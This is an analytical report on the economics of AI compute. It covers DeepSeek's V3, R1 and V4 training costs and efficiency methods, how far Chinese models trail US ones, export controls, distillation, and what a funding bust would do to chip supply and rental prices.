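The most famous number about V3 is its training cost, $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by counting 2.788 million chip-hours and assuming a rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek owned its chips, so nobody paid this amount. It is roughly what it would have cost another company to repeat the run on rented chips, if it already knew exactly what to do.

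DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and ablations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes eight models, with up to 229 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to test multi-token prediction and the new load balancing. By the 6ND rule, these tests took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the final run, and they cover only two of the ideas in V3. The figure also excludes salaries and failed experiments. If SemiAnalysis is right about the $500 million, DeepSeek had invested about 90 times the headline figure in chips.

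Commentators who contrasted $5.6 million with the billions that American developers spend were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. Amodei thought DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from what US laboratories spend, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He didn't have DeepSeek's accounts, but a company with tens of thousands of Hopper chips must have been expensive to run.

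### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, the version that had been through pretraining only. It first produced an experimental model, R1-Zero, and then R1 itself. For problems with answers that a program can check, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares every answer with the rest of its group. If r is the reward for an answer, its score is

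(r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods get the comparison from a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's method needs no critic, which saves compute and memory on any chip.

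A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of training R1. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 chip-hours. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent, about 5% of the total for V3.

On the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%, about the same as o1. R1 also came close to o1 in competitive programming, but it did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (72% against 76%) and much worse on a test of factual knowledge (30% against 47%). Reinforcement learning taught the model to reason but added few facts, which models learn mostly in pretraining.

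A new training method doubled the AIME score with a twentieth of the compute, which is encouraging for a developer that can't afford a larger pretraining run. But the $294,000, like V3's $5.6 million, covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek had first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on its A100s. It also needed a strong model, V3, to start from, and it didn't have to discover that reasoning models were possible, because OpenAI had shown that four months earlier.

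### A leap or a step on the trend

Llama 3.1 405B and V3 came out five months apart. Even if compute requirements fell tenfold a year, the fastest of the broader estimates, they would fall only 2.6× in five months. By this comparison, V3's 11.5× gain was far above the trend.

However, comparing V3 with Llama exaggerates DeepSeek's advance. Meta had kept close to its earlier designs and deliberately chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable, although mixture of experts was already several years old. In the July 2024 interview, Liang already considered Llama's design two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and inference cost. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a gain of 11.5× takes a little over two years, and at 10× a year it takes just over one. V3 was therefore on trend if Meta's methods were one to two years out of date, which seems about right.

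Amodei, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, called V3 "on-trend at best" and put it close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If efficiency improves 3× to 10× a year, it would improve 2× to 7× in that time. Outsiders lack compute figures for those models, so they can't check whether V3 did better than this, and Amodei had an interest in playing it down. Epoch AI, which had no such interest, also saw V3 as another example of a long-running trend.

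Part of V3's advantage also came from its data. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming in the training text, and V3's base model beat Llama most clearly in those subjects. It scored 62% to Llama's 49% on competition mathematics problems. Llama was very slightly better at plain text prediction, and the two were about even on general knowledge questions. These results, all from DeepSeek's own tests, suggest that V3 roughly equalled Llama as a general language model while using much less compute, and surpassed it in mathematics and programming.

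V3's efficiency is therefore best explained by one large saving that Meta had passed up, several moderate ones, and very good engineering. This supports one part of Frey's case, since one of the best-supplied developers in the world had neglected a worthwhile saving. The instability that worried Meta also turned out to be manageable, since DeepSeek never had to go back and repeat part of the training run. But mixture of experts, the source of the large saving, has since become common, and Meta adopted it in its next generation of models, so a bust could not produce that saving again.

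### Did the shortage produce the methods?

DeepSeek's engineers describe V3 as a response to their hardware. They designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000 because of what they call policy and regulatory constraints.

But High-Flyer was economising before any controls existed, when it could buy as many chips as it could afford. For its 2021 cluster it bought a version of the A100 server that had 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard model at 60% of the price. It connected the servers with 122 network switches instead of the 1,320 that the standard design would have needed. The whole cluster cost about half as much as the standard one. An and colleagues made up for the weaker connections with software that overlapped communication with calculation, the same approach that DeepSeek later took with V3.

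The export controls probably changed the details of DeepSeek's engineering more than its overall direction. Without them, DeepSeek might have used tensor parallelism and written less custom communication code. It would still have had reason to develop mixture of experts and latent attention, which also let it cut its prices so far in 2024 that larger Chinese companies had to cut theirs too.

With more chips, DeepSeek would presumably have used the same methods to train a larger model. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told Congress there was some merit in the claim that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that it was wrong to conclude that developers don't need huge numbers of advanced chips.

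### A shortage of chips is not a shortage of money

DeepSeek differed from a developer in a bust mainly because it could still buy everything except the chips it wanted most. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year, with $70 million going to compute and $30 million to researchers. If an export ban halves the compute it can get, it spends $35 million on chips and has $35 million left over. It can use that money to more than double its research staff, buy permitted chips or test ideas that may not work. If a bust halves its budget instead, and it cuts everything equally, it has $35 million for compute and $15 million for researchers. Its compute falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the bust it has less than a quarter of what it could spend under the ban on researchers to look for better methods.

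A bust might make chips cheaper to rent. If rents fell by 30%, the remaining $35 million would rent as much compute as $50 million did before. Under a chip ban, by contrast, a buyer may have to pay smugglers' prices or settle for worse hardware. A developer with some cash in reserve could therefore get more compute in a bust than under a ban.

DeepSeek's funding also gave it time for research. Liang could let a team work for months on one researcher's idea about attention because High-Flyer didn't expect a product. A developer whose investors had left would find it hard to justify spending that long on one idea.

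DeepSeek's compute was also growing. V3 had almost three times as many parameters as V2, released seven months earlier, and needed about 60% more computation per token. DeepSeek could still use its A100s from 2021 for trials, which left the newer H800s for the final runs. Everyone else's compute was growing fast too, and DeepSeek benefited from their work. It took multi-token prediction from researchers at Meta and could learn from whatever the leading models had shown to be possible. In a worldwide bust, the leaders would be short of both chips and money, and there would be fewer new results to borrow.

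A hedge fund's profits were enough to train V3 and R1, but by July 2026 DeepSeek was seeking more outside money, partly to expand its computing capacity (Fortune, 2026). Hardware was also still scarce. Leaked minutes of an investor meeting that month, summarised in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, show that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new AI chips, fewer than larger Chinese internet companies received.

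## DeepSeek-V4 and the gap between China and the frontier in 2026

Chinese developers had worked under US chip controls for three and a half years when DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. V4 can take in a million tokens at once, about the length of several long novels, and at that length it uses far less computation per token than DeepSeek's previous model. V4.1-Flash, released in September, needs even less memory. Chip scarcity gave DeepSeek good reason to look for such savings. But DeepSeek also trained V4 with more compute than it used for V3, apparently on restricted chips, and it could learn from the discoveries American developers kept making.

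### Compressing a million tokens

An agent that works for hours adds every file it opens and every test result to its context. Its cache, which stores the keys and values for all earlier tokens, keeps growing, and so does the work of searching it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the new models, describes two ways of shrinking the cache. Compressed sparse attention merges the entries for every four tokens into one weighted average, and the model learns during training how to set the weights. A small component called the indexer scores the merged entries for relevance to the current token, and the attention step uses only the highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges the entries for every 128 tokens, which leaves few enough that the attention step can use them all. Both methods also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most.

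According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), nearly all the layers of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, alternate between these methods. With a million tokens of context, a layer that merges four tokens at a time stores 250,000 entries and one that merges 128 stores about 7,800, for an average of about 129,000. DeepSeek's 2025 model, V3.2, would store a million per layer, about eight times as many. V4 also stores most of the numbers in 8 bits. DeepSeek says V4-Pro's whole cache is 10% the size of V3.2's.

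With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs to produce a token. V3.2's indexer searched all million entries. V4-Pro's indexer searches a quarter as many, in only about half of the layers, and uses 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computation. Compression doesn't reduce the work in the rest of the network, where V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion. V4-Pro therefore probably needs more operations than its predecessor for a short question.

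V4.1-Flash saves more memory by letting groups of layers share cache entries and by storing most of those entries in a 4-bit format. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as that of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. V3 needed about 70,000 bytes per token. A million tokens would therefore take up 70 gigabytes with V3, most of an H800's memory, and less than one gigabyte with V4.1-Flash.

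V4.1-Flash also uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads, compared with 16 billion for each token it writes. Its upper 20 layers take their main cache entries from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half of the network. The saving in compute suits agents, which read far more than they write.

### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

These savings are smaller in pretraining. Developers pretrain mostly on shorter texts, where attention takes a smaller share of the computation. Pretraining also requires the model to predict every token, so it can't skip the upper half of the network as it does when processing a prompt.

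More efficient inference can still help research by freeing chips. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research. If a new model can serve the same customers with 30 chips, the developer can use 70 for research, 75% more than before. The next model may take just as much compute to train, but researchers can test more ideas before they train it.

Reinforcement learning benefits more directly. If generating the model's attempts takes 80% of the compute and a new method halves that compute, the whole process needs only 60% as much. DeepSeek made a similar gain in V4 by overlapping communication and calculation more tightly. It reports that inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning. It tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

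However, cheaper answers also attract more use, which can occupy the chips that efficiency frees. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers. In their article, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), they estimate that China was using about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, more than twice as many as the main American and European suppliers handled. Official Chinese figures imply about half that total. Azhar and Petrovic think serving users may take half of China's AI compute.

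### DeepSeek's training runs grew too

Using the same rule of thumb as for V3, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, V4-Pro's pretraining took

C = 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost three times as much as V3. The table gives the same estimate for DeepSeek's other recent models.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
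|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

DeepSeek's largest pretraining run grew about 2.3× a year over the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. That is less than half the long-term rate at the frontier, but still substantial growth.

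The smaller models are the best evidence that DeepSeek also made training more efficient. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although its pretraining took three quarters as much compute as V3's. V4.1-Flash's base model was about as good as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5–10% better on held-out tests. It needed less than half as much compute as V4-Pro's and came out five months later. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sevenfold a year, which is within the range of estimates for the frontier.

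One pair of models can't establish a trend, especially when their developer chose the tests. DeepSeek also attributes part of the improvement to better data. Still, an improvement of this size without a larger pretraining run is encouraging for developers whose compute might stop growing.

Post-training is less encouraging, because DeepSeek says it used no new algorithms to post-train V4.1-Flash. It built automated systems to produce more data and practice tasks, and gradually scaled up reinforcement learning. Both need chips, which a developer with a fixed supply would have to take from other work.

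### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek estimated in April that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months and judged V4-Pro similar to GPT-5.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI calculated that V4-Pro would look only about two months behind the frontier on the tests in DeepSeek's report. V4-Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

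CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall and second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But K3 was not especially efficient. On the office test it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took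 nearly an hour per task.

K3 was also much weaker at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed this in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Recent reports disagree about how far Chinese models trail the frontier. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index. Both reports can be right only if the best closed models improved a great deal in six weeks. Ahmed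 (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages can make two models look closer than they are. If one model scores 95% on a test and another 92%, the gap is about 3%, but the weaker model makes 60% more mistakes.

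A lag of four to eight months is therefore a fair estimate for general ability. The lag may be much longer for skills that developers can't easily improve by training for well-known tests.

### The compute gap and the claim of 4 to 7 times

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that American AI companies had about three times as much compute available as Chinese ones in 2023, and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. The gap between individual developers can be larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

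Chinese chipmakers can't yet close the gap. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, about a tenth as many as Nvidia shipped in 2025. Each is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chinese developers also have less money. AI startups in China raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the US.

But China's compute has kept growing. The gap with the US widened from threefold to eightfold, so if American compute grew about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, 3.3× a year, China's grew a little over 2× a year, close to the growth of DeepSeek's pretraining runs. China's experience is therefore evidence about slower growth in compute, but weak evidence about a freeze or a cut.

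Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese developers had as much compute for training at the end of 2025 as American developers had in mid-2023. If ability depended only on compute, Chinese models would have been at least two years behind. The actual lag was six to eight months, so Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese developers get 4 to 7 times as much from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

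That prediction assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant over time. But a Chinese developer with an American developer's 2023 compute doesn't have to use 2023 methods, because many of the better methods found since then are public. Suppose that developers in both countries use equally good methods and the Chinese have an eighth of the compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15× a year, with fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, the Chinese will trail by

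ln 8 / ln 15 ≈ 0.77 years

or about nine months. This is close to the lag that CAISI measured. So most of the puzzle disappears without any special Chinese efficiency, although a lag of only four months would still suggest some.

By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly ten times as much as V4-Pro's pretraining. If efficiency improved 3× to 10× a year, it would have improved 2× to 5× in the eight months between the two models. V4-Pro was therefore 2 to 5 times as efficient as the trend would predict. The true figure is probably lower, because V4-Pro's total leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

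Azhar and Petrovic also point to low prices, having found that Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as V4-Pro for input and 28 times as much for output. Prices are weak evidence about how much compute a model needs, because they also depend on how much profit a company is willing to give up. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 well above V4-Pro, and two weeks before Azhar and Petrovic's article appeared, it had listed V4-Pro's prices at four times the level they used. When CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven tests, V4-Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

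The newsletter Understanding AI, whose reporter travelled with Azhar and Petrovic's group, concluded that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. Azhar and Petrovic heard the same complaint from every developer they visited. With less compute, researchers run fewer experiments and train smaller models. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer that gets twice as much from each chip will still fall behind a rival with eight times as many chips.

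Scarcity may even make developers miss some efficiency gains. Azhar and Petrovic report that several Chinese developers accept only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20%. This rule saves testing and engineering time, but a developer that follows it will reject four changes that each improve efficiency by 15%. If those gains multiplied fully, they would raise efficiency 1.75×.

### Restricted chips

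China's AI developers may also have more compute than outsiders think. In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of the parameters in openly released models. Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers, whose exact pattern depends partly on the type of chip used to generate them. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern.

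DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings for patterns that matched these traces. Both V4 models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as did Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and exporters need a US licence to send Blackwell chips to China. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent matched Hopper chips. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

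The traces show which chips generated the starting numbers. DePue infers that the same kind of chips did the training, which is likely but not certain. The traces can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies also use data centers in Malaysia and Singapore, and they can legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026).

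Nanos and colleagues think many restricted Nvidia chips reached China itself, with a combined power demand they estimate at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so the difference includes servers that passed through other countries. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

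If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 750,000. DePue estimates that V4-Pro's training run needed 2,000 to 2,500. If such chips are missing from the estimate that China has an eighth of America's compute, Chinese developers are less efficient than they appear. If China had a quarter of America's compute, for example, an apparent efficiency advantage of 4 to 7 times would shrink to 2 to 3.5 times.

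DeepSeek could probably have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell chips. At the speed it reached with V3, its 2,048 H800s would have finished the pretraining in a little over five months. But DeepSeek couldn't have used those chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or customers during that time. Slow connections also seem to have become less of a problem, since for V4 DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could reach, although it also redesigned how it spread the work across chips.

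### Distillation from American models

Distillation could explain much of V4-Pro's remaining advantage. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's training without paying for it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI notes that developers can distill R1 with around 4 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

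The savings from distillation are harder to measure. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens as they did. Other improvements also contributed, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. It guesses that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. A reduction of that size would be enough to explain why V4-Pro seems 2 to 5 times as efficient as the trend predicts, although nobody has shown how much DeepSeek relied on Claude's answers.

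Small models can learn only part of what a stronger one can do. R1 solves 80% of the AIME mathematics problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solves 73% and one with 1.5 billion solves 29%. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests but worse in general. This could help explain V4-Pro's weaker results on CAISI's private tests, though ordinary tuning to public tests might have the same effect.

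Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. American developers can restrict who uses their best models or keep those models to themselves. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind.

### The follower's advantage

Even without access to a leader's models, a developer can save compute by learning which ideas worked. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute to explore ten research directions, 10 units on each, and only one succeeds. A follower that is no better at research but knows which direction succeeded might need 20 units to work out the details, including a few mistakes of its own, which is 80% less than the leader used.

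A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. Several developers similarly built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the pretraining of its base model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

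Chinese developers also learn from one another. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024 and published the method. Azhar and Petrovic write that it had spread to models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group within about a year. This much sharing reduces the compute that a country with many small developers wastes on repeating the same research.

Even with copying, research still takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A follower that learns a new method may need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders copy too, especially when followers publish their work. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through their own ideas, copying and distillation.

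### When the leader slows too

Chinese developers have not fallen much further behind their American rivals since 2023, although their compute grew more slowly. But the leaders set the pace with rapidly growing compute, and the Chinese developers benefited from the leaders' experiments and models. Their record therefore doesn't show that the whole industry could keep up its present pace with slower growth in compute.

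In a worldwide bust, followers could keep advancing as before for a while. If the best American models stopped improving altogether, a Chinese developer eight months behind could catch up in about eight months at its old pace by distilling those models and copying the methods behind them. After that, it would have no stronger model to learn from and no successful rival to show it which ideas were worth testing, so it would have to pay for its own failed experiments, as the leaders do now.

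A bust might also spread the leading developers' knowledge faster. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish many of their methods, but researchers who lost their jobs there would take what they know to new employers. Developers with weaker methods could then improve quickly without more chips. The best developers would gain much less, because they already use most of what those researchers know.

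## The chips a bust would leave behind

By the end of 2026 chipmakers will probably have sold AI chips equal to more than 50 million H100s, and over half of that computing power will be less than a year old. A bust would not remove these chips, but whether developers could keep enlarging their training runs on them depends on who owns the chips, how long they last and how much they could earn from other uses.

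### The stock at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to the H100's. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that pace, sales would rise from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to about 33 million in 2026, bringing total capacity from 20 million to about 53 million. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of total capacity at 2.6× in a year, which would give almost the same total for 2026.

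The growth rate was about 6× in 2023. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Some of the chips sold have not been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If it takes one, about 42 million will be running at the end of 2026, and another 11 million will be awaiting installation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives figures that imply 44 million as early as July, but they seem to include sites still under construction.

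### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
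| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6 million H100-equivalents, a little under 40% of the number probably running. OpenAI had about 100,000 two years earlier. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expected its computing power to grow about fourfold again, to around 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

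In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and development, down from a higher research share in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research compute, as in the 2024 estimate, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total. The division has probably changed since, because AI agents now use a growing part of the research compute, but no leading developer has published a newer breakdown.

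A small share of such a large stock is still a lot of compute. If OpenAI used 10% of 7 million H100s for a year, at 30% of full speed, it could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times as much as Grok 4's training run used. Outsiders don't know how large OpenAI's latest runs were, so OpenAI may already have used some of this room for growth.

### Deliveries after the money stops

New capacity would keep arriving for some time after a bust began. Epoch AI estimates that a developer buying tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year for them. An ordinary AI data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one takes two to three, as does a power plant to supply it. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years. These projects can go faster, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but a company short of money has little reason to hurry.

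If deliveries continued for only two more quarters at the late-2026 pace of about 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the stock would grow by another 40%. The increase could be smaller, because buyers would try to cancel orders and lenders could withhold money they had not yet released.

Suppliers had planned for much more. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a June JPMorgan forecast that shipments would rise from 16.3 million chips in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The forecast counts physical chips, many of which are several times as fast as an H100.

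The same delays would slow a recovery. If investors came back after two years, developers could rent idle chips immediately, but they would wait years for new data centers, and longer if chipmakers had stopped expanding their factories.

### Rents in the autumn of 2026

Chips became more expensive to rent for most of 2026. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that developers charged less for AI output over the same period.

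Rents for Nvidia's newest chips then began to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the Blackwell-generation B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in November, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For most types of contract, this was the first monthly fall on record. SpaceX cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

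The decline was uneven. In the last full week of November, the rental price of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while that of the slightly older B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, and still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. He runs SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this.

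SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply rather than weak demand. About 300 megawatts of capacity returned to the market when a new US export rule forced the owners to replace their foreign customers. A programme backed by Nvidia is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. If extra supply alone can cut rents by 10% in a month, a bust that also removed some customers could cut them much further.

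### When an old chip is not worth its electricity

Epoch AI says AI chips generally last several years, though the exact figure is disputed. It also says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Rental prices suggest that chips stay valuable for at least four years. The H100 came out in 2022, and in mid-October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Almost two years earlier, DeepSeek had assumed a price of $2 an hour for the similar H800.

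Switching off a chip doesn't recover its purchase price, so it makes sense only when the rent no longer covers electricity and other running costs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an illustrative power need of 1,500 watts for an H100 and its share of the server. At an assumed electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 12 cents an hour. Rents would have to fall by more than 95% before they no longer covered the electricity. Even if cooling, repairs and staff raised running costs to 60 cents an hour, rents could fall by more than three quarters and still cover them.

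Owners would shut down older chips first. An A100 uses 8 cents of electricity an hour but does about a third as much work as an H100, so it needs about 24 cents of electricity to do what an H100 does in an hour. If a glut pushed the H100's rent down to 20 cents an hour, the A100 would no longer earn enough to cover its electricity, while the H100 still would.

In a boom, owners may replace chips that still earn more than they cost, because a newer chip would earn more from the same power connection. In a bust, fewer new chips would need the space and power, so owners would have reason to run the old ones until they broke.

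Ageing would shrink the stock of AI chips only slightly at first. Chips sold before 2025 make up about 7 million of the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would cut the total by about an eighth. But most of the rest date from 2025 and 2026, so if they lasted six years and nobody replaced them, the stock would shrink rapidly in the early 2030s.

### When owners fail

Whoever took over a bankrupt owner's chips could rent them out for less. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. To recover that over five years of constant use, an owner has to earn $1.14 an hour per H100 equivalent, on top of interest and running costs. Someone who bought the site out of bankruptcy for 30% of its cost would need only 34 cents.

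Few owners are likely to fail, however. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Most of them have large profits from other businesses and would not have to sell their chips. The remaining 29% was still more than three times what OpenAI was using, so even modest sales by neoclouds could greatly increase the compute of a single developer with money to spend.

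### Moving chips to training

A developer without more chips can also enlarge its training runs by giving training a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI argues that this may let developers keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one to two years, even if growth in their total compute slows.

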